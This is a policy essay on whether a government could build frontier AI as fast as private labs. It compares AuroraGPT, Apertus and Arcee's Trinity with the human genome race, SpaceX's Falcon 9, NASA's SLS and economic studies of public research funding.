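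Trinity was cheap to build. Arcee says it spent about $20 million on all its 2025 models, including salaries and computing. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had $30 million in the bank when it decided to build them. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, said he had "bet the company on it". As with the Tesla loan, an Energy Department official would have gained little if such a bet had succeeded.

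The Energy Department could have afforded $20 million. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects in science, including $30 million for one at Argonne (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). But it spread the money over many projects, mostly at its own laboratories.

The government's part has moved quickly so far. The U.S. Department of Energy opened a website for outside contributions on the day of the announcement. Organizations offering scientific text and code for the early stages of training had until August 14 to apply, and those selected had to deliver by August 28. That left two weeks to review each offer's scientific value, legal rights and technical fit. The department plans new rounds every three months.

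Arcee promised to release the model before the end of 2026. It did not appear to be out by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the arrangement will produce a good model or meet its deadline. Reflection AI, another American startup, also agreed in May to provide open models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

### Money, shared machines, goals or government?

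AuroraGPT had a small budget and little computing time. Argonne National Laboratory paid for it from an internal fund for the lab's own research ideas, according to *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025). Argonne announced that the project also won 770,000 node-hours on Aurora for 2025. That is equivalent to using the whole machine for about three days.

Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Foster's slides assumed that Aurora could do about 9 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second on this kind of work, so the training would need the entire machine for five months. Argonne could have provided that only by turning away most of Aurora's other users.

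But a shortage of computing time doesn't explain why the team stopped at 7 billion parameters. On the same assumption about Aurora's speed, the 2025 award could have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on more than 5 trillion tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter run should have needed less than 4% of the award. Aurora was probably slower than assumed in the slides, and the team also needed time for experiments and failed runs. Even so, unfamiliar chips and immature software seem to have held the project back at least as much as the size of its award.

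Sharing a supercomputer also makes it harder to change plans. Scientists who wanted time on Aurora in 2026 through the Energy Department's main competition had to apply by June 16, 2025, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. They competed with researchers studying subjects such as molten salts and turbulent fluids, and a typical award was 500,000 to 1 million node-hours. This is a sensible way to share a national facility, but a private lab can assign more chips to its best new idea the same week.

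The public teams also had different goals from the private labs. Argonne described AuroraGPT as a pilot project to develop methods that other scientists could use. Its planned results included datasets, software and better ways to test models on scientific questions, as well as the model itself. The Apertus team published its training data methods and code, tried to respect website owners' wishes about AI training, and gave unusual weight to languages other than English. Some of these choices restrict what a model can learn from, and others take effort that a private lab would spend on raising its model's scores.

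Argonne has done better with AI that supports its existing research. Its weather model AERIS, also from 2025, ran on about 121,000 of Aurora's tiles, nearly the whole machine. Foreman reports that the model's medium-range forecasts beat a leading conventional system and were competitive with Google DeepMind's GenCast.

Marin, a noncommercial project outside government that trains language models in public view, has used donated computing power to attempt a much larger model than AuroraGPT's. In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on chips from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that pretraining was due to finish on December 1. The run needs roughly thirty times as much computing as AuroraGPT's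 7-billion-parameter model. Since Marin is noncommercial too, a lack of commercial motive can't be the main reason AuroraGPT stayed small.

Being a public project doesn't by itself seem to have slowed Apertus much. Its core work took eight months, while Arcee, a private company with a similarly modest budget, needed six months to work up to Trinity Large. Apertus's computing would have cost between $12 million and $18 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. The two models are too different to show which team was faster, but the Swiss were clearly not several times slower. Coles and colleagues don't mention any wait for a contract, a budget vote or permission to hire, though they were writing about engineering and might have left such delays out.

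Apertus also avoided most of the rules that would slow down an American state project. The Swiss had already bought Alps, so they didn't need a new purchase, building or power supply. None of the work was secret, so the university researchers didn't need security clearances. A government that tried to build a frontier model would have to buy hundreds of thousands of chips first. Apertus is good evidence that public engineers can train a model well once they have suitable chips, but very little evidence of how fast a government could get them.

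Argonne waited years for its Aurora supercomputer, and when it arrived, it was harder to use for language models than the Nvidia machines private labs were buying. A state AI project could avoid this delay by ordering standard chips, though it might still have to choose them years too early.

### The argument over public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, argues that the government should own and operate some cloud computing, data and AI models, and should regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

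The Vanderbilt paper argues that contracting takes longer than building in-house, so an agency with its own AI staff could respond sooner to a new security need. It also argues that these staff would help the government judge what companies are selling, and that officials can study the dangers of frontier models properly only if the government has its own models. It predicts that people who believe in the mission will work for less than private labs pay.

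Glenn Lockwood, who worked on supercomputers at an Energy Department laboratory and later at Microsoft, strongly disagrees that contracting is slower than in-house work. He thinks large supercomputers arrive late because nobody has built anything like them before, and a government that built them itself would face the same risk. He also thinks the paper's suggestion that staff would be cheaper is absurd, since agencies would have to match private pay and offer a culture that suits the best researchers.

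Lockwood points out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already run the nearest thing America has to public AI infrastructure, largely through contractors. Moving this work into federal agencies would subject it to more rules and oversight and make it less agile. He considers a government effort to build its own frontier models alongside the private ones "not tractable, full stop", and would rather have the government work with the companies.

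Lockwood's view of contractors fits the evidence better than the paper's does. The largest language models reported to have been trained on Aurora were the work of Intel's engineers. Staff from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, helped the Swiss team solve its problems and co-wrote its engineering paper. The Energy Department had its own laboratories but still chose Arcee. However, Lockwood relies more on experience and rhetorical questions than on data, and Apertus shows that a public team can at least train a respectable model on a budget that many governments could afford.

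Lockwood is less convincing about dependence on private suppliers. The Vanderbilt paper warns that a company could withhold an important product because its leaders disagree with government policy, and he asks when a major technology firm has ever done so. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models is close to an example. A government doesn't have to train a model itself to avoid this problem. If Arcee delivers Genesis-Science-1 as promised, the national laboratories will have their own copy of the weights and can keep using the model even if they fall out with the company, though they would need a new partner to build the next one.

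## Public and private teams on the same task: the genome, rockets and the economic evidence

Apertus gives only a rough idea of whether public or private teams are faster, because the two seldom attempt the same thing at the same time. But in the late 1990s, a government project and a company were both trying to read the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA.

### The genome race

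The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion effort led by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department. American university laboratories did much of the work on government grants. The Sanger Centre in England, funded by the Wellcome Trust, a charity, did about a third of the sequencing. The project had public goals and mostly public funding, but few of its scientists were civil servants.

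By May 1998 the public laboratories had finished only a few percent of the genome. That month the biologist Craig Venter, who had once worked at NIH, announced a company with the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer. The company, soon named Celera, planned to sequence the whole genome in three years for about $300 million.

The machines of the time could read only about 500 letters at once, so both teams had to cut DNA into fragments, read them and fit them together where they overlapped. The public project first divided the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each piece belonged. It then shredded each piece and read the fragments. This was slow, but a fragment could end up in the wrong place only within its own piece. Celera shredded the whole genome at once, read both ends of millions of fragments and used a computer to assemble them. This saved the time spent on mapping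 but made assembly harder, because about half the genome consists of sequences that occur in many places.

The public project could have tried Celera's method first. James Weber and Eugene Myers had proposed it for the human genome two years earlier, but the project's leading scientists rejected it as too risky. Myers then went to Celera and helped write its assembly software. NIH reviewers had also refused to fund Venter's trial of the method on a bacterium, which his team had nearly finished. The reviewers had some reason for caution, because that bacterium's genome is more than a thousand times smaller than ours and has few repeats. But a company needed to convince only its investors to take the risk.

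The public side reacted quickly to Celera. Within days the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre, which it could do without asking a legislature. That autumn the project's American leaders moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. NIH concentrated its money on three big university centers. The public laboratories also bought large numbers of a new sequencing machine from Celera's sister company, which profited from both sides of the race. By June 2000 the laboratories were together reading 1,000 letters of DNA a second.

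Competition probably doesn't explain all of this. The new machines would have gone on sale anyway, and the project had always planned to speed up once the mapping was done. Congress was also doubling NIH's budget, so money was available. The rough draft is harder to explain without Celera, because the project had been aiming for a finished sequence and many of its scientists disliked publishing anything less.

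President Clinton announced a joint result at the White House on June 26, 2000, with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American public effort. Neither side had a complete genome. The public laboratories had no way to assemble their fragments until Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote a program to do it in about a month, finishing a few days before the ceremony. The public project published a finished sequence in April 2003, while Celera turned to developing drugs.

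Celera also used data from its competitor, the public project, whose laboratories posted new sequence online within 24 hours. The company had planned to read each part of the genome about ten times, to catch errors and fill gaps, but it stopped at about five and added the public data. Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in 2002 that Celera's published genome therefore didn't prove that its method worked. Celera's scientists disagreed, and in 2004 they published an assembly that used only their own data. The method worked, and most later projects adopted it, but the public data still made Celera's 2000 deadline easier to meet.

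The public and private genome teams spent similar amounts on roughly the same task and finished at about the same time. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, later estimated that producing the public draft cost about $300 million worldwide, similar to Celera's $300 million. People often conclude that Celera was ten times cheaper because they compare its spending with the full $3 billion public budget, which also paid for maps, the genomes of other species, better machines and research on ethics.

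This is encouraging for public projects, but the public genome project had an eight-year head start on Celera. A state AI project would start late, as Celera did, but could download much less of its rivals' work because AI labs keep so much secret.

### What Celera's terms did to later research

Celera sold access to its data. Academic scientists could look at it for free but could not pass it on, and companies had to pay and negotiate a license before selling a product based on it. These terms applied to a gene only until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took two years at most. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this to measure how the restrictions affected later work.

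She compared nearly 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that were already public. By 2009, a diagnostic test existed for about 3% of the Celera genes and just over 5% of the genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. Across her comparisons, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and the gap persisted after the genes became free.

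One worry is that the public laboratories started with the genes already known to be important. To address this, Williams adjusted for earlier research on each gene and followed the same genes before and after they became public. Some of the missing research may also have moved to other genes, in which case medicine as a whole lost less than 20% to 30%. Her estimate compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened had they always been public. Without Celera, many of those genes would have been sequenced later, so we can't conclude from her result whether Celera's entry was good or bad overall.

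Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found that patents on genes had little measurable effect on follow-on research. The difference may be that a patent must describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera restricted access to the data itself. Private AI labs mostly restrict access too. If the same pattern holds for AI, a public project that released its models would help outside researchers even if it reached each level of AI no sooner than the labs. A secret state project would lose that advantage, as the wartime inventors under secrecy orders did.

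### What NASA thought Falcon 9 would cost

The best-known comparison of public and private costs concerns Falcon 9, the rocket that SpaceX first launched in June 2010. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used a cost model based on past space projects to estimate that the rocket would have cost $3.98 billion under the agency's traditional methods and about $1.7 billion with "a more commercial development approach". In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk, the company's founder, put the actual cost at just over $300 million and the time from blank sheet to first launch at four and a half years.

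The $4 billion figure spread widely, but NASA soon replaced it. Its staff visited SpaceX and learned that the rocket used more existing hardware than they had assumed, and that some of the weights in the model were in the wrong category. The revised estimate was $1.38 billion by the traditional approach and $443 million by the commercial one, which reduced the ratio from thirteen to one to about three to one.

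About half of the revised gap comes from items that NASA included in the traditional estimate but left out of the commercial one: $104 million for the contractor's fee, $94 million for program support and $285 million for contingencies. A private company also needs a contingency reserve, so leaving it out makes the commercial estimate too low. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the favorable assumptions that the analysts chose for the commercial version: no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and a fixed commitment of funds.

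The settings still indicate what NASA's own analysts believed. Of the six factors, they gave the most weight to oversight, then to changing requirements, and the least to annual funding, which did so much damage to the Super Collider. SpaceX's own explanation was that it had a smaller workforce and fewer layers of management, and did most of the work itself. It estimated that every dollar it sent to an outside supplier really cost it $3 to $5, because of the suppliers' own overheads and profits. NASA did not study the difference in detail.

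I trust Musk's figure more than the model's because SpaceX built the rocket and NASA found the company's staff numbers consistent with the claim. But public money paid for a good part of it. NASA contributed $396 million to developing Falcon 9 and its cargo capsule, and paid each installment only when SpaceX reached an agreed milestone. Falcon 9 is therefore evidence about who should do the work and under what contract, but provides little evidence on whether the government should pay for it.

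### The Space Launch System and two kinds of contract

NASA's own large rocket is the Space Launch System, or SLS. Congress ordered it in October 2010, told NASA to reuse Space Shuttle parts and contracts where practical, and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022. Companies such as Boeing build it, but NASA sets the design and directs the work.

George Scott, then NASA's acting inspector general, told Congress that each of the first four Artemis missions would cost at least $4.2 billion to launch, on top of $42 billion already spent on development. The $4.2 billion includes the Orion crew capsule and the ground equipment. The rocket alone would still cost more than $2.5 billion under a new contract that NASA hoped would halve its price, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Audit calls NASA’s goal to reduce Artemis rocket costs ‘highly unrealistic’* (2023).

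SLS can lift about nine times as much as the first Falcon 9, so SpaceX's larger rockets make a fairer comparison. Those rockets have also been late. SpaceX said in 2011 that Falcon Heavy would first launch in 2013, but it didn't fly until 2018.

Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending* reports that the rocket's engine and booster contracts ran $6 billion over budget, and that auditors criticized NASA's use of cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a company's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $100 million and wants $10 million in profit, but the job costs $150 million. The government would pay $160 million under a cost-plus contract with a $10 million fee, and $110 million under a fixed-price contract, which would leave the company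 with a $40 million loss.

Cost-plus contracts exist because few companies will promise a price for something nobody has built. They also let the government change its requirements without renegotiating the whole contract. But they give the company less reason to keep costs down, and NASA's recent record is bad. *Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), from NASA's Office of Inspector General, examines four parts of the Moon program that NASA decided that year to cancel or repurpose.

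| System | Early contract value | Value when NASA stopped work | Contracted delivery, early and latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful upper stage for SLS (Boeing) | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | March 2021; latest date unspecified |
| Adapter for that stage (Dynetics) | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021; September 2028 |
| Second launch tower (Bechtel) | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | March 2023; May 2026 |
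| Living quarters for a lunar space station (Northrop Grumman) | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025; October 2026 |

The contractors were responsible for some of this. Bechtel underestimated how complicated the tower would be, and NASA had to pay the difference. But NASA signed the tower contract before settling the design of the upper stage the tower was meant to serve, and its own changes added $203 million to the adapter.

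A fixed price does not make up for bad planning. The living quarters had one from 2021 to 2024, yet NASA's target launch date had a less than 1% chance of being met, according to several of its own schedule analyses. NASA later went back to cost-plus, saying that a fixed price was hard to administer for a development project.

### Do fixed prices make companies faster?

NASA's lunar landers are the best recent evidence that fixed-price contracts limit cost growth. SpaceX's contract has grown by 6% since 2021 and Blue Origin's by less than 1% since 2023, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. But both companies are behind schedule. SpaceX's lander was originally supposed to carry astronauts to the Moon in 2024. The auditors concluded that it would not be ready even by June 2027, as quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026).

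Smaller fixed-price projects have also slipped. NASA expected its small robotic landers to take an average of 30 months from contract to launch, but its inspector general found that they were taking 44. The fixed prices put financial pressure on the new companies building the landers. The inspector general thought a fixed price was the wrong choice for spacesuits because nobody had developed a complete new suit for NASA since the 1970s (Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG*).

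Fixed-price contracts seem to protect the government's budget much better than its schedule. A company that is losing money on a fixed-price job has a reason to finish it, but also a reason to move its best engineers to more profitable work. A state AI project could reasonably buy a data center at a fixed price, but it would struggle to buy AGI that way because no company could sensibly quote a price for it.

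Programs can also save time by testing less. NASA doesn't require the uncrewed trial landings to include life support or the elevator that astronauts would ride down from SpaceX's 171-foot lander. Officials told the auditors that they had weighed risk, cost and schedule when they left out life support, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026).

### The Moon program in late 2026

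SLS carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Two months earlier, NASA had changed its plans for the missions that follow. Artemis III was to have been the first landing, but it will now test one or both landers in Earth orbit, with two landings planned for 2028 (Spaceflight Now, *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*, 2026). The test has already slipped from mid-2027 to late 2027 (*Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*). In October, NASA had still not set a firm date for it (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026) or chosen which company's lander to use first (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). In 2021, the inspector general expected the first landing in 2026 (CBS News, *NASA's Artemis moon program facing rising costs and delays*, 2021).

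NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, puts much of the blame on the agency and on Washington. In a speech that Cowing (2026) published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, Isaacman promised to end programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed". He blamed layers of process, lobbying by suppliers and a habit of trying to please everyone. Isaacman has paid SpaceX to fly him to space twice, so he is not a neutral judge of the older contractors, but the inspector general's reports mostly support him.

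He also pointed out that in 1968 and 1969 NASA went from its first crewed Apollo flight to a Moon landing in nine months. Public ownership alone can't explain why SLS was slow, because NASA was just as public then and relied heavily on cost-plus contracts. But it had one clear goal, a deadline and a budget that peaked at more than 4% of federal spending. China's space program, the competitor Isaacman now worries about, is also run by a state.

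### Who pays and who does the work

Economists have studied public research spending in much larger samples. Most of their studies examine who pays for research, but the question for a state AI project is largely who performs it. The government can pay a company, a university or its own laboratory, and a study that combines them can't show which is fastest.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant change since the Second World War in Congress's research funding for five big agencies. They identified changes made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, such as the launch of Sputnik, and tracked what followed. Extra nondefense research led to more innovation and eventually to higher business productivity, with a return of 140% to 210%. That means an additional dollar of accumulated research goes with $1.40 to $2.10 of additional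 output a year.

These returns are very large, and probably depend a good deal on a few episodes like the space race. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, values the approach for its breadth, since one successful program may not be representative of the rest. But the productivity gains took most of a decade to appear, so while they are a good argument for funding basic research, they don't help predict whether a government could train a model within a year.

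*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that government research funding increased private research spending rather than displacing it. In data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and on French companies, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defense research predicted from national military budgets, which depend more on wars and rivalries than on an industry's prospects.

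That is an average across industries in which companies could usually hire more researchers. In frontier AI, where people and chips are scarce, a state project might mostly raise salaries and chip prices, at least for the first few years.

The way a government asks for research matters too. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, studied small Air Force research awards. In a conventional competition, officials specify the technology they want. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. They compared companies that barely won with those that barely lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

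Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about five percentage points, and made it more likely to win a later military contract outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional award had no clear effect on either, though it helped companies win more conventional awards. The open competitions attracted younger companies that had seldom worked for the military, which explains some of the difference but apparently not all of it. These awards began at around $50,000, so the result is better evidence about how to find new ideas than about how to run a giant project. It does suggest that a state project should not specify its technical approach in detail, as Japan mistakenly did with logic programming.

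In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley study the economic effects of NASA's race to the Moon. They used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to identify what NASA would need to match, then compared American counties whose industries already worked on such technologies with counties whose industries did not. NASA's spending increased manufacturing output and employment in the space-related industries, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending would have. The Moon landing was still a technical triumph. Economic growth was never the program's main purpose, so the study is poor evidence about how well NASA did its job.

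### Measuring speed

The four economic studies and the work on ARPA-E's startups measure patents, investment or output over periods of years, so a project that finished six months late would look almost the same in their data as one that finished on time. None of them compares a public team with a private one on the same task.

Broader comparisons are difficult because governments usually take on work that companies have declined. No company would have paid to start on the genome in 1990, and Celera entered only when new machines had made it possible to finish within three years. If public projects are slower on average, that is partly because they start earlier and attempt things that are less certain to work. Private companies chose to pursue frontier AI, so public successes in fields they neglected may be weak evidence of how a government would do against them.

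Companies also differ a lot from one another. In September 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts for the same task, carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion. SpaceX first flew astronauts in May 2020. Boeing followed four years later, in June 2024, and its capsule had so much trouble with its thrusters that NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. A similar difference between two teams could easily decide a single race between a public team and a private one, like the race to sequence the genome.
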